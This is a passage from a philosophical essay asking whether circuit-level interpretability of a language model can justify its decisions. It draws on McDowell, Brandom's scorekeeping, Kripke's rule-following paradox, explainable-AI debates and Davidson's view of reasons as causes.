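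McDowell concedes that if every action falls under a law in some description, it is unclear how another description could make it free. He says the simplest response is to deny that everything that happens falls under laws, but that this calls for a further account of how free and law-governed events are related. He doesn't provide one there. This is a serious gap because stepping back from an inclination is supposed to involve this kind of freedom.

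### Wright's doubts

Wright questions the assumption that experience supports a belief in much the way a premise supports a conclusion. He suggests that a person's belief may be justified simply because she forms it by looking and is justified in taking her eyesight to be working. Then no experience with content would have to justify the belief, and the argument about excuses would lose an essential premise. Wright expects McDowell to reply that this doesn't explain how beliefs come to be about the world at all.

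McDowell's later work suggests an answer closer to Wright's, since he agrees that not all support works like a premise. Arguing against Brandom, who thinks observers need not know that they are reliable, McDowell says that someone can support the claim that a thing is green by saying "This is a good light for telling the colours of things by looking", without inferring the colour from the light. But the support still comes from something the observer knows and can say.

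Wright's other objection is that second nature explains too little. Someone who wonders how the natural world can contain "demands of reason" already knows that children can be educated. A philosopher who believed in a supernatural power to detect reasons could also agree that an ordinary upbringing awakens it. When critics in Münster pressed him on a similar point, McDowell said he needed only a reminder that responding to reasons is part of normal human development, not a detailed story connecting it with natural laws.

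That may help someone who was worried that reasons are occult, but it won't satisfy a naturalist who wants to know how creatures made of ordinary matter came to respond to them. Wright seems to be right about this. But his objection does limited damage to the case against mechanistic justification. That case depends on the distinction between explaining an event by its reasons and explaining it by its machinery, which Wright accepts, but not on McDowell's account of how reasons fit into nature.

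## Brandom: reasons as commitments that others can hold one to

For McDowell, people respond to a reason as such when they can step back from it and ask whether it is a good one. Robert Brandom, his colleague at the University of Pittsburgh, explains this ability by how people treat one another. Anyone who makes a claim takes on a responsibility, which other people keep track of and can call on the speaker to meet. Brandom set out this view at length in *Making It Explicit* (1994) and more briefly in *Articulating Reasons* (2000). He is more exact than Sellars or McDowell about what someone does in giving a justification, which makes it easier to ask whether a circuit could do the same.

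Sellars wrote of a "game of giving and asking for reasons", and Brandom takes the phrase almost literally. *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, a chapter of the later book, starts with a toy game in which players put down counters with sentences on them. A player's score is the set of sentences he is prepared to assert. A move is an assertion, and not just a noise, only if it obliges the player to make other moves. A player who puts down "The swatch is red" ought to add "The swatch is coloured". If he doesn't, he has broken a rule, but he is still in the game. Brandom allows that someone might have a belief from which nothing follows, such as that cows look goofy, but he thinks a person's beliefs couldn't all be like that.

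A *commitment* is what a claim binds the speaker to. Brandom argues that the game of giving and asking for reasons also needs *entitlement*, the right to a commitment, because asking for reasons would make no sense if speakers were automatically entitled to every commitment. If a man's only reason for claiming that a horse will win is that he dreamt it, he is committed to the claim but not entitled to it. Brandom calls two claims incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. People can still contradict themselves by making both commitments, but they aren't entitled to both.

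The two standings, commitment and entitlement, also distinguish two kinds of inference. Anyone who says that a woman has preeclampsia is committed to her being pregnant or having recently given birth. Her symptoms support the diagnosis more weakly, since they may entitle a doctor to make it, but a more cautious doctor could accept that she has those symptoms and still decline to make it. Most medical evidence supports a diagnosis in this weaker way.

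### Keeping score on a diagnosis

In Brandom's full account, someone who asserts something undertakes a commitment and claims to be entitled to it. She also licenses other people to repeat the claim and use it as a premise, and she owes them reasons if they challenge her. Others normally assume she is entitled to the claim until someone has grounds for doubt, since otherwise every reason would need a further reason before anyone could use it. The challenger needs grounds too, so repeating "How do you know?" isn't enough.

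Suppose Dr Patel and Dr Grant are discussing a patient like the woman in the preeclampsia prompt, while a medical student listens and keeps score of their commitments.

| Move | Patel's score | Grant's score |
|---|---|---|
| Patel says the patient has preeclampsia. | Committed to the diagnosis and to what follows from it, such as that the patient is in danger. Entitled by default. | No new commitment, but he may repeat the diagnosis on Patel's word. |
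| Grant says it isn't preeclampsia, because a scan showed gallstones and they explain the pain. | Still committed, but her entitlement is in doubt until she answers. | Committed to the gallstones and to denying preeclampsia. The scan entitles him to make the challenge. |
| Patel says the patient's blood pressure is 162/98, which gallstones don't explain. | Committed to this too, and entitled to the diagnosis again. | Still entitled to the gallstones, but not to the denial unless he has an answer. |
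| Grant says pain can raise blood pressure. | Her entitlement is in doubt again. | Committed to this general claim, and entitled to it as common medical knowledge. |
| Patel says a midwife measured it again after the pain had eased, and it was just as high. | Entitled once more. If anyone questions the reading, she can refer them to the midwife. | Has no reply left, so he isn't entitled to the denial. |
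| Grant accepts the diagnosis. | Unchanged. | Drops the denial, keeps the gallstones, and is now committed to preeclampsia, with Patel's reasons to support him. |

From the first line, Patel is committed to the claim that the patient is in danger, whether or not she has thought of it. A search of her brain at that moment might therefore find nothing that corresponds to this commitment. She gains and loses entitlement because of what Grant says and how she can answer, though her confidence may stay the same throughout.

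In Brandom's view, each participant keeps score from his or her own standpoint. The scores can differ, and none is official. Patel already knew about the midwife's reading, so by her own score she was entitled to the diagnosis throughout. The student also has to distinguish the commitments he *attributes* to Patel from those he *undertakes* himself. Brandom uses this distinction to analyse knowledge. When the student says Patel knows that the patient has preeclampsia, he attributes a commitment to her, attributes an entitlement to it, and undertakes the same commitment himself. This is a more definite version of Sellars's idea that calling someone a knower does more than describe her.

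If Patel had answered Grant with a recording of her brain activity, she would have taken on a commitment about her brain. Her entitlement to the diagnosis would have been as doubtful as before, unless she could add that doctors whose brains are in that state are usually right.

### The parrot and the thermostat

Sellars contrasted Jones, who says "This is green", with a thermometer. In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom makes a similar comparison with a parrot trained to say "That's red" when it sees red things and a thermostat that turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees. The parrot and the thermostat both sort their surroundings into kinds by responding to them, but so does a lump of iron, which rusts in some environments and not others.

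A parrot that squawks at red things and a person who reports that something is red both have what Brandom's *Overcoming a Dualism of Concepts and Causes* calls a *reliable differential responsive disposition*, a dependable tendency to respond in one way to one kind of thing and differently to others. A scientist could describe this tendency without mentioning reasons. But the person also treats "That's red" as following from "That's scarlet", as implying "That's coloured" and as ruling out "That's green". The parrot doesn't treat its squawk as following from, implying or ruling out anything, though a listener may infer from it that there is something red in the room.

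For Brandom, having a concept is the practical ability to tell what follows from applying it, what would support applying it and what would rule it out. So nobody can have only one concept, which he writes would be "the sound of one hand clapping". On this view, a language also couldn't consist entirely of observation reports, because a report has content only if people can use it in further reasoning.

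On Brandom's account, unlike Sellars's, Jones doesn't need a view about his own reliability. Someone else can regard him as reliable and treat his reports as evidence, as long as he understands what he is saying. So the two-year-old who says there is a dog could know it, if she has some grasp of what follows from her words.

Claude 3.5 Haiku does better than the parrot on at least part of this test. Its response to the symptoms of preeclampsia had consequences inside the model that affected which question it suggested. This doesn't settle whether an AI system can undertake a commitment at all. Even the inferential part of the test concerns what *ought* to follow from what, while the connections in the graph show only what tends to activate what. In the model that learned from corrupted records, equally strong connections might lead from the same symptoms to gallstones.

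Brandom (2018), in *Inferentialism, Normative Pragmatism, and Metalinguistic Expressivism*, distinguishes the scientific question of how people or machines manage to think from the philosophical question of what counts as thinking. He includes artificial intelligence among the fields that work on the scientific question, and circuit analysis belongs there too. But if the rules for using a concept are just patterns in how people or machines actually use it, a good enough answer to the scientific question would also answer the philosophical one.

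### Regularism and the many-rules problem

*Regularism* is the view that a rule is nothing more than a regularity in behaviour. Using the word "red" correctly is then using it as people regularly do, and a mistake is a departure from that pattern. Regularism is appealing partly because the more obvious view, that rules are instructions people consult, fails. Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that an instruction can itself be followed correctly or incorrectly. If following it correctly always took a further instruction, nobody could ever begin. Brandom accepts this argument and concludes that some standards must exist in what people do before anyone puts them into words. Regularism is the simplest account of how they could.

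The difficulty is that any stretch of behaviour has many regularities. The standard illustration comes from the American philosopher Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke imagines someone who has done many additions but never with a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant *quus*, which Kripke defines as follows:

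$$x \oplus y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The answer is 125 by addition and 5 by quaddition. All her past answers fit both rules, because the rules differ only for numbers she has never tried. So if correct use means continuing the pattern of her past answers, both 125 and 5 are correct. The sceptic could have chosen any other number for the second line of the definition, so any answer she gives will continue some pattern that fits her past answers. She could then never make a mistake, but it must be possible to break a rule.

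The sceptic is asking what fact about her makes it true that she meant addition. He doesn't really think she meant quaddition. She might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps of stones together. The sceptic can reply that all her past counting also fits "quounting", which gives the same result as counting unless one of the heaps has 57 stones or more.

A regularist could include what she is disposed to do as well as what she has done. If she would have answered 125 last year, she wasn't quadding. This rules out quaddition, but it makes her dispositions the standard, and people can be disposed to make mistakes. A child who always forgets to carry will answer 115, because she writes down the 5 from 8 + 7 and then adds 6 and 5. Her teacher says she is adding badly, but on the dispositional view she is correctly computing a different function, addition without carrying. Kripke also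 points out that people's dispositions don't cover every sum, since some numbers are too long to take in during a lifetime. But his main objection is that the meaning of "plus" is supposed to settle what she *should* say, and a disposition settles only what she *will* say.

Brandom makes the same case against regularism in the first chapter of *Making It Explicit*. Philosophers often call this argument the gerrymandering objection, after the practice of drawing electoral boundaries to get the result one wants. If a regularist chooses one pattern as the real rule, something other than the behaviour has to make that choice correct.

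### Does opening the system help?

Kripke's sceptic mostly argues from what people have done and would do. A researcher who has traced a model's circuit can also see how it produces its answers. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the rough size of the sum, another determines that it ends in 5 because the numbers end in 6 and 9, and the model combines the two to get 95. The second group can also help with many sums the model has never seen.

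If a researcher fully understood such a circuit in a small network that had never been given a number above 56, she could check whether any part of it tests for numbers of 57 or more. If none did, she could predict that the network would output 125 and not 5. She could also distinguish mechanisms that give the same outputs, such as the hand-built network and the transcoder that skipped its second stage.

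The researcher's best argument is that a circuit lets her tell errors from the system's normal working. Suppose a network adds correctly except when given 20 + 24, which it answers with 2024 because a memorised pattern for dates overrides the pathway that adds. She can identify both pathways, show how one interfered with the other, and get 44 by removing the memorised pattern. "It adds, but sometimes a date pattern interferes" seems a better description of this network than any strange rule that happens to fit all its answers. If so, she has found a mistake by studying the mechanism, without assuming anything about what the network ought to do.

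A normativist will ask why the date pathway counts as the interference. Training may have set the weights of both pathways in the same way, and each behaves reliably. If the network were meant to recognise dates, the addition pathway would count as the interference instead. The circuit shows that the two pathways compete, but the researcher needs to know that the inputs were supposed to be sums to say which one interfered with the answer.

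The same thing happens if the circuit does contain a test for 57. Two customers might buy identical copies of a network that answers 5 to 68 + 57. The first wants a calculator, so her copy is faulty. The second is a philosophy teacher who wants a machine that quadds, so hers works perfectly. A researcher would find exactly the same things in both copies, but 5 is a mistake only in the first. Kripke argues similarly that whether an ordinary machine has malfunctioned depends on what its designer intended it to do, so nobody can tell from its physical workings alone.

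A naturalist might answer that addition is simpler than quaddition, and that a system's rule is the simplest one that fits it. That may help against the sceptic when nothing in the circuit tests for 57. It doesn't help the first customer, because the simplest rule that fits her calculator is quaddition, and the calculator is still faulty.

I think the normativist is right about circuits considered by themselves. A circuit can greatly narrow down what a system will do on new inputs, but it doesn't determine which of those outputs would be wrong.

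This result is narrower than it may sound, since designers' intentions, customers' intentions and a network's training are also facts about the world. Many naturalists look for standards in such facts, especially in facts about a system's function.

The problem also affects the labels on an attribution graph. The model trained on corrupted records has features that people would probably label "gallstones", because they activate for patients whose records list gallstones. But these features also activate for patients like the woman in the prompt. The causal evidence fits the label "gallstones", under which the model has misclassified her, but it also fits "gallstones or preeclampsia", under which the model has classified her correctly.

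### Where the norms come from

Brandom doesn't share the sceptic's worry that there may be no fact about what anyone means. He traces the worry to a "conjuring trick", the contrast between how people actually use words and how they ought to use them. Using a word correctly is something people actually do, so the worry arises only if a philosopher insists on describing their use without words like "correctly".

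Brandom holds that people institute the standards by treating one another as committed and entitled. *Making It Explicit* illustrates this with a community in which nobody may enter a certain hut without showing a leaf from a certain tree. The others beat anyone who tries to enter without one. They thereby treat the leaf as a licence, though they may have no word for "licence" and have never stated the rule. The leaf had no such significance before they adopted the practice, and examining the leaf would not reveal that significance now.

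If this were the full account, the many-rules problem would return. The beatings so far fit both the rule "no entry without a leaf" and the rule "no entry without a leaf until the river next floods". The community might also beat someone by mistake, for example because they failed to notice his leaf. More generally, *Indeterminacy and Norm-Grounding in Brandom* (2020), a blog essay, argues that Brandom has to identify people's attitudes to norms without presupposing what those attitudes are about, and that no amount of behaviour or disposition seems enough to do this.

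Brandom responds that it is, in the book's phrase, "norms all the way down," because the beatings themselves can be correct or incorrect. A punishment can also be a change of standing, such as losing the right to attend a festival, and that right exists only because of further norms. The student in the dialogue can likewise keep score badly. Patel's actual commitments depend on how it would be *proper* to keep her score.

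The obvious objection is that this explains norms in terms of norms. Describing the practice as correct or incorrect assumes what Brandom set out to explain, but describing it purely as behaviour exposes him to his own argument against regularism. *Pragmatics, Pittsburgh style* (2008) lists avoiding circularity among the aims of the scorekeeping account and discusses how far the account succeeds. In *Genuine Normativity, Expressive Bootstrapping, and Normative Phenomenalism*, Lauer (2009) thinks the book has a reading that is neither circular nor reductive, but says that this reading requires correcting Brandom's description of his project.

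*Brandom on the sources of normativity* describes Brandom's project as taking the social norm as a primitive concept and building a theory of meaning on it. This isn't circular, because someone can explain what "preeclampsia" means by saying which claims commit and entitle doctors to which others, while leaving "commit" and "entitle" unexplained. But Brandom doesn't explain how norms arose among creatures that had none, which is disappointing because his hut example makes it seem that he will.

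Critics have also questioned Brandom's basic concepts. Brandom says that someone who asserts that the swatch is red *ought* to add that it is coloured. But after Patel's last reply, Grant is still committed to denying preeclampsia, and to whatever follows from that denial, even though he ought to give up the denial rather than draw those conclusions. So being committed to a claim can't simply be an obligation to accept it. Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, rejects Brandom's comparison of commitment and entitlement with obligation and permission, and doubts that commitment is a normative concept at all. If that doubt is sound, a naturalist might be able to describe commitment, which is half of the score, in ordinary causal terms. Entitlement, the half that matters for justification, would be harder to describe this way.

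A different worry is that norms instituted by a community would make the community infallible. Nineteenth-century doctors commonly bled women with eclampsia, the seizures that preeclampsia can lead to. They licensed one another to recommend bleeding, but that didn't make it good for the patients. Brandom agrees that a community can be wrong, and he argues that the rules of the game already separate what is true from what anyone is entitled to say. "She has preeclampsia" and "Doctors are entitled to say that she has preeclampsia" are incompatible with different claims. If no doctor had ever existed, the second would be false, but the first could still be true. So the first claim isn't about doctors or their attitudes.

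This shows that the two claims differ in meaning. It is less clear that it shows how a community's practice could be answerable to the patient's actual condition when the practice consists only of people assessing one another. Brandom needs that condition to help determine which moves are correct. He can point out that observation reports are moves in the game and that things in the world prompt them, as the midwife's reading did. But a reading counts for or against a diagnosis only under the rules for using it, and a naturalist can fairly ask what makes those rules the right ones.

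Brandom's argument against regularism doesn't rule out a naturalist answer. He allows that someone could begin with correct and incorrect uses of words and later explain them in terms of physics, biology or social science. He cites Fodor's and Millikan's theories as examples.

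## The argument that circuits cannot justify, premise by premise

Sellars, McDowell and Brandom explain norms in very different ways, but their views support a common argument against mechanistic justification. None of them puts it in exactly these words:

1. To justify a decision is to show that good reasons support it.
2. A mechanistic account of a decision states only what produced it.
3. No statement of what produced a decision amounts to a statement that good reasons support it.
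4. So no mechanistic account justifies a decision.

Premise 1 describes something people do for one another, as Dr Patel did when she told Dr Grant about the patient's blood pressure. People subject to automated decisions want it too. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, distinguish how a system produced an outcome from why the outcome is right, and hold that explaining one doesn't directly address the other. *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* argues that what people hope to get from explanations may be impossible to extract from an automated system, and recommends judging these systems by their outcomes. A reliabilist, who thinks a belief is justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs, would reject premise 1 altogether, because on that view a belief can be justified even if nobody has shown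 anything.

Sellars, McDowell and Brandom each defend something like premise 3. In Sellars's example, a psychologist can explain why Jones repaid the money without agreeing that Jones owed it. In McDowell's, a hypnotised man has a belief with a cause but no grounds. Brandom argues that a regular pattern of use doesn't settle which uses are correct.

Even if all these arguments failed, a weaker premise would be enough to show that circuits cannot justify a decision. If a nurse had typed in another patient's blood pressure by mistake, the preeclampsia graph would still be accurate in every detail, but the diagnosis would have lost much of its support. A circuit analysis covers only the network and leaves out the patient, whose condition the diagnosis has to fit. A naturalist can accept this and still believe that support is just a matter of how often women with such symptoms have the disease.

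### Three conclusions

People can take line 4 to mean any of three things:

- A graph does not by itself entail that the decision is justified.
- Nothing in a graph can be a reason for the decision.
- A graph is irrelevant to whether the decision is justified.

The argument establishes at most the modest claim about entailment. If Sellars is right that calling something a reason goes beyond describing it, "Her blood pressure is 162/98" doesn't entail that anyone is justified in suspecting preeclampsia either. But her blood pressure is still a reason to suspect it, so a fact can support a decision without entailing that the decision is justified.

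A normativist who wants to show that nothing in a graph can be a reason needs the extra premise that what produces a decision can't also count in favour of it. An example from the philosopher Maria Alvarez, quoted in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), suggests why someone might believe this. John punches Peter because he knows that Peter has betrayed him. John's knowledge explains the punch, but his reason for it is the betrayal, which is a fact about Peter. In the same way, activity in the blood-pressure features helps explain the model's answer, but the reason to suspect preeclampsia is a fact about the woman. Naturalists who think a cause can also be a reason will reject the extra premise.

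The claim that a graph is irrelevant needs a different premise, namely that facts about how a decision came about are never evidence about whether it is justified. A blood-pressure monitor's service record doesn't entail that any reading was correct, yet a doctor who doubted a reading might ask to see it. Anyone who calls graphs irrelevant has to explain how they differ from such a record. "Justified" can also mean either that good reasons support the decision or that the model made the decision *on the basis of* those reasons. In the second sense, graphs would be irrelevant only if causal evidence couldn't help identify the reason the model acted on, and whether it can is a separate dispute.

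### What the labels add

Premise 2 seems false of any published attribution graph, because the graph's labels, such as the names of symptoms and diseases, do not belong to a purely causal vocabulary.

A purely causal account is possible in principle. *What is Interpretability?* argues that making a phenomenon more complex never makes it unexplainable. Its explanation of why a network put an image in a certain class, which Páez, in *Axe the X in XAI*, quotes at length, lists the weight of every connection along with the numbers that encode the image. Páez objects that someone who had the whole list still couldn't relate it to the features of the image, since in such a network the effect of changing one input depends on all the others. (Páez also says that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, but researchers who have the network can simply read them.)

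A list like this fits premise 2 perfectly, but for a diagnosis it would never mention preeclampsia, and nobody would offer it to a colleague as a justification. People might instead offer the labelled graph, because its labels supply the content that a reason needs. *Making AI Intelligible* points out that reasons have content, and that we need to know what a system said before we can ask for its reason for saying it.

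The normativist can answer, with Sellars, that the labels add an interpretation. Researchers could replace "preeclampsia" with a serial number and make the same predictions about what happens when they suppress the group. They would lose only the idea that the group's activity is *about* a disease. An obstetrician may also read the arrow from high blood pressure to preeclampsia as "is evidence for", because she already knows that it is, though the arrow stands only for an influence between features. *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence* quotes a definition that fits this case, on which whether something is an explanation depends partly on what the person receiving it knows and wants.

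An interpretation can still be good. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) uses a formal theory of reasons to interpret a network's neurons as reasons, and tests these interpretations by intervening on the network. It takes up the philosopher David Chalmers's proposal that interpretability researchers should describe AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, such as beliefs and goals. Chalmers admits that no broad and reliable techniques for this exist yet.

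So the normativist should amend premise 2 to allow that a labelled account also states what the causes *represent*. Premise 3 then has to be that stating what caused a decision and what those causes represent never amounts to stating that good reasons support it. This seems right, because every label on a graph of the model that learned from corrupted records could be accurate and appetite would still be the wrong thing to ask about.

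### Zerilli and Baum on a model's reasons

If labels reveal what a model represented, they might also reveal its operative reasons. Philosophers have debated this mainly in connection with explainable AI, the broader effort to make the outputs of opaque systems understandable. Most of its methods don't trace circuits. LIME, for example, builds a simple model that approximates the original for inputs similar to the one being explained, then uses it to find which parts of that input mattered most. When LIME's developers applied it to a network that distinguished wolves from huskies, they found that the network relied on snow, which was in the background of most of its training photographs of wolves.

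Zerilli (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, restates this finding as an inference: snow indicates a wolf, this image has snow in it, so it shows a wolf. The restatement relies on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett calls the *intentional stance*, the strategy of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. This strategy works well for chess computers. Zerilli claims only that something plays the role of beliefs when we interpret networks, not that networks literally have them.

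One of Zerilli's examples is a network that scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. Suppose it has learned to rate people as high-risk if they are over 21 and their offence scores above 8 out of 10 for seriousness, or if they have a long record or have behaved badly in prison. An observer who knows this can predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old with a first offence of seriousness 7 will be rated low-risk. Zerilli thinks an explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often good enough if it is brief and yields reliable predictions. If a town council bans tall buildings, residents would learn more from hearing that it wants to protect the local recreation grounds than from seeing scans of its members' brains. Zerilli argues that if we accept such explanations from officials, we should normally accept them from machines that do officials' jobs.

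*Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* objects to this comparison, arguing that giving a reason tends to change what people do next. A doctor who says she asked about vision because of a patient's high blood pressure will try to be consistent with that reason when she sees the next patient. When LIME's users learn that a network relied on snow, the explanation has no such effect on the network.

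Zerilli concedes that these explanations only purport to justify. They let someone who already knows about wolves, sentencing, or chess judge the decision. The concession is necessary because an explanation can reveal that the network's reason is a bad one, as it does in the snow case. Another system links asthma with recovery from pneumonia, probably because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively. A doctor needs to know this before she can judge the system's advice. So even if Zerilli is right that explanations can give a model's reasons, the claim about entailment still holds.

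*Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) makes the bolder claim that explainable AI can provide public justificatory reasons for the outputs of opaque systems. Peters points out that we may be unsure what caused an output, but that some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable in any empirical science. This is a good reply to the worry that an explanation might be mistaken, but it doesn't address premise 3, which would apply even to an explanation known to be correct.

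In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) want explanations that let someone take responsibility for a decision made with a machine's advice. In their main example Herbert, a personnel manager, thinks April is one of the three best applicants for a job, but the company's software leaves her out of the top three. Without an explanation, he can't tell whether he or the software is wrong. The software may be biased against Black women, or it may have detected that people with April's qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Herbert needs to know the software's operative reasons, which Baum and colleagues call motivating reasons, so that he can compare them with his own.

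They adopt a "functional picture" on which a system's operative reasons are the pieces of information that play a certain role in determining its output. The system doesn't have to be aware of them. It counts as reasoning if it is disposed to reach certain conclusions when it has certain information. Even if there is no reasoning process inside it, they think people can still explain its behaviour well enough by interpreting it systematically from outside.

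In one version of the story, April got into Yale after her mother bribed the university. The software treats the bribe both as cancelling the value of her place at Yale and as a sign that she lacks integrity. Herbert, who isn't very scrupulous, agrees about Yale but thinks a rich, well-connected family would make her an asset. If he knew only that the software would have recommended April if there had been no bribe, he couldn't tell which of these roles the bribe had played. An attribution graph might do better, because it could distinguish features that weaken Yale's influence from features that lower April's ranking directly.

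### Graff's two arguments

In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) argues against Zerilli and against Baum and colleagues. Theories of how someone's operative reasons explain their action fall into two main families, and Graff thinks explainable AI fits neither.

On causal or dispositional theories, an operative reason depends on the states that moved the agent or on the agent's dispositions to act. But a state can move someone without giving him a reason. Hunger moved the walker in the hills, but his reason was the storm he expected, which he took to *favour* turning back. Graff calls taking something to favour an action a normative attitude, and holds that operative reasons require such attitudes. So a model's causal states would have to ground normative attitudes before an explanation could cite the model's reasons, and Graff finds it unclear how they could.

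Interpretive theories require an explanation to show the decision in a positive light from the decision-maker's own point of view. Graff infers that the explainer must be able to answer further normative questions about the decision-maker accurately, such as why snow seemed to her to count in favour of "wolf", and that we must be able to assume she has concerns and beliefs we can recognise. A person might say that wolves live in cold places and that she wanted to get the animal right. Graff argues that black-box models and the methods for explaining them don't meet these conditions.

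Graff concludes that causal explanations suit these systems better and warns that talk of reasons may lead users to expect too much of them and rely on them too heavily. That could happen, but the snow case suggests that such talk can also have the opposite effect, since anyone who learned that network's "reason" would trust it less.

### What they can answer

Baum and colleagues can reply to the causal argument that they never required a normative attitude. In their functional picture, information can favour an output "in the system's eyes" simply by playing the right role. But Brandom's thermostat then seems to have a reason to turn on the furnace, because information about the temperature determines what it does. Baum and colleagues could require more structure, such as weighing considerations against each other and treating some as cancelling others, as the hiring software does with the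 bribe. But a cloud also cancels the sun's effect on a solar panel, and nobody thinks the panel takes the cloud to be relevant. Graff seems right that something is missing, but saying it is unclear how a model could have a normative attitude is a challenge, not a proof that it couldn't.

Zerilli partly answers the interpretive argument by saying that a system's job gives it a recognisable aim, such as scoring prisoners, but admits that such aims are rather trivial. Graff's demand for *accurate* answers is harder to meet. Zerilli describes a network that scores prisoners by age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. An explanation that cited race might predict the network's scores well, and Zerilli would call it somewhat misleading but still valuable. However, it would be the wrong answer for anyone who asked what the network had relied on, so an explanation can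 predict well without meeting Graff's demand.

Circuit analysis helps with accuracy, since researchers can test a suspected reason by suppressing its features. In the preeclampsia graph, the features for confirming signs also suggest that the patient's vision matters because disturbed vision would help to confirm the diagnosis. But the graph shows only how strongly the features for high blood pressure and preeclampsia are connected, not why high blood pressure should count towards the diagnosis. Unlike the classifiers Zerilli discusses, Claude 3.5 Haiku can also give such reasons in words, as it did in its rationale, though they may not match its computation.

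Baum, Eva Schmidt and Timo Speith, who worked together on the 2022 paper, have since made a stronger claim. In a talk summarised in the programme of Utrecht University's March 2026 workshop, *Opportunities and Limits of Artificial Moral Agents* (2026), they argue that explanations citing an AI system's own reasons can be faithful descriptions of what drives its outputs, not just convenient fictions. The summary doesn't mention Graff. *The Reasons of AI Systems*, by Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, starts from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. A normativist will ask why working well is evidence of having reasons, since a good thermostat works well too. In an interview, *Let's Talk AI with Eva Schmidt* (2025), Schmidt allows an important difference between people and machines. Human beings have powers they can exercise or not, whereas a fragile glass breaks whenever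 something strikes it hard enough. Current AI systems plausibly lack such powers.

Graff's doctoral dissertation, *Decision-makers without Reasons*, restates the case against Baum and colleagues and also argues that present AI systems don't have moral reasons because they don't share our "form of life", Wittgenstein's phrase for the shared activities in which human language has its place. Graff still thinks such systems might respond well enough to the morally important features of a situation in limited domains. If having moral reasons depends on sharing a form of life, better attribution graphs won't settle whether a model has them, because the graphs describe only what happens inside the model.

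## First naturalist reply: a cause can also be a reason

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) did much to discredit the view that reasons can't be causes, a close relative of the premise that what produces a decision can't also count in favour of it. Many philosophers held this view when he published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963. They thought that "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" didn't give a cause of Gilbert's kneeling. *Reasons, actions, and the will* credits Davidson with demolishing that consensus. *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson 2001) reprints the paper alongside "Mental Events" (1970), which explains how a reason could be a physical event.

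### Davidson's "because"

Davidson calls the reason that explains an action its *primary reason*. It consists of an attitude in favour of actions of a certain kind, such as wanting to do them, and a belief that this action is of that kind. Suppose a man flips a switch because he wants to turn on the light. Unknown to him, a prowler outside sees the light and realises that someone is home. Davidson says the man did only one thing, which we can describe as flipping the switch, turning on the light or alerting the prowler. Wanting to turn on the light was his reason for flipping the switch, but not for alerting the prowler. So whether a reason explains an action depends on how we describe the action.

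People often have more reasons than they act on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* describes a man who moves his hand and would like to swat a fly, relieve a cramp and wave in greeting. Any of these wishes would make the movement sensible, but he may have moved his hand because of only one. Davidson argues that the wish the man acted on is the one that caused the movement. He offers this more as a challenge than a proof, since he thinks nobody else has explained what "because" means here.

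A wish and a belief can cause a movement without being the person's reasons for acting. Suppose a woman at an auction wants a painting and believes she can bid for it by raising her hand, and the thought excites her so much that her arm jerks upwards. Her wish and her belief caused the movement, but she didn't raise her hand for a reason. Davidson accepted that attitudes have to cause an action in the right way, and doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is.

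All of this concerns operative reasons. Davidson allows that giving someone's primary reason always justifies the action in a "somewhat anaemic" sense, because it shows that there was something to be said for the action from the agent's point of view. The walker's reason for turning back in the hills justifies his action in this sense, although no storm was coming. *Reasons for Action* (2011) argues that Davidson's account makes it hard to accommodate the agent's own reasons. The walker, for example, would explain himself by mentioning the weather, not his beliefs about it.

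A simpler case also shows that what causes a decision can be a reason for it. A patient's high blood pressure produces a high reading, which leads her doctor to order a urine test. Her blood pressure helps to cause the order and also counts in favour of it. But her blood pressure isn't part of any circuit, so a naturalist who thinks that events *inside* a network can be reasons needs the argument of "Mental Events".

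### One event under two descriptions

Davidson starts that paper with three claims that seem inconsistent:

- Some mental events cause physical events, or physical events cause them. If someone sank the *Bismarck*, for instance, his decisions helped to sink it.
- Where one event causes another, a strict law covers them both.
- No strict laws predict or explain mental events.

To support the last claim, Davidson asks how we could define the belief that there is life on Mars in terms of behaviour. We might say that a man has this belief if he says "Yes" when asked whether there is life on Mars. But his answer shows what he believes only if he understands English and means to answer the question, and each condition we add mentions another mental state. Davidson thinks this happens because we can attribute beliefs to people only by making overall sense of them. If the man's "Yes" conflicted with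 everything else he said, we would reconsider what he had meant by it. Physicists don't have to make rational sense of particles, and Davidson concludes that no strict law could connect the mental and physical vocabularies, because their standards differ so much.

Davidson reconciles the three claims by distinguishing events from descriptions of them. In the encyclopedia's example, a bomb brings down a bridge, and the explosion is the most newsworthy event of the day. The most newsworthy event of the day therefore brought down the bridge, but saying so wouldn't help anyone understand why it fell. Causes have their effects however we describe them, but laws are linguistic and cover events only under suitable descriptions. So a decision that causes someone's arm to move must have a description that fits a strict law. Davidson argues that this description can't be mental and must therefore be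 physical, which makes the decision a physical event. He calls this view *anomalous monism* and adds that two events can't differ mentally without also differing physically.

If he is right, premise 3 of the argument against mechanistic justification can't show that the events in a circuit aren't reasons. Premise 3 is that no statement of causes, even with labels, amounts to a statement of support. But two statements can differ in this way and still describe the same event. A statement about a finger and a switch doesn't amount to a statement about a prowler, yet flipping the switch and alerting the prowler were the same action. Similarly, activity in Claude 3.5 Haiku's blood-pressure features could be the same event as the model's taking the patient's blood pressure to be high, even if premise 3 is true.

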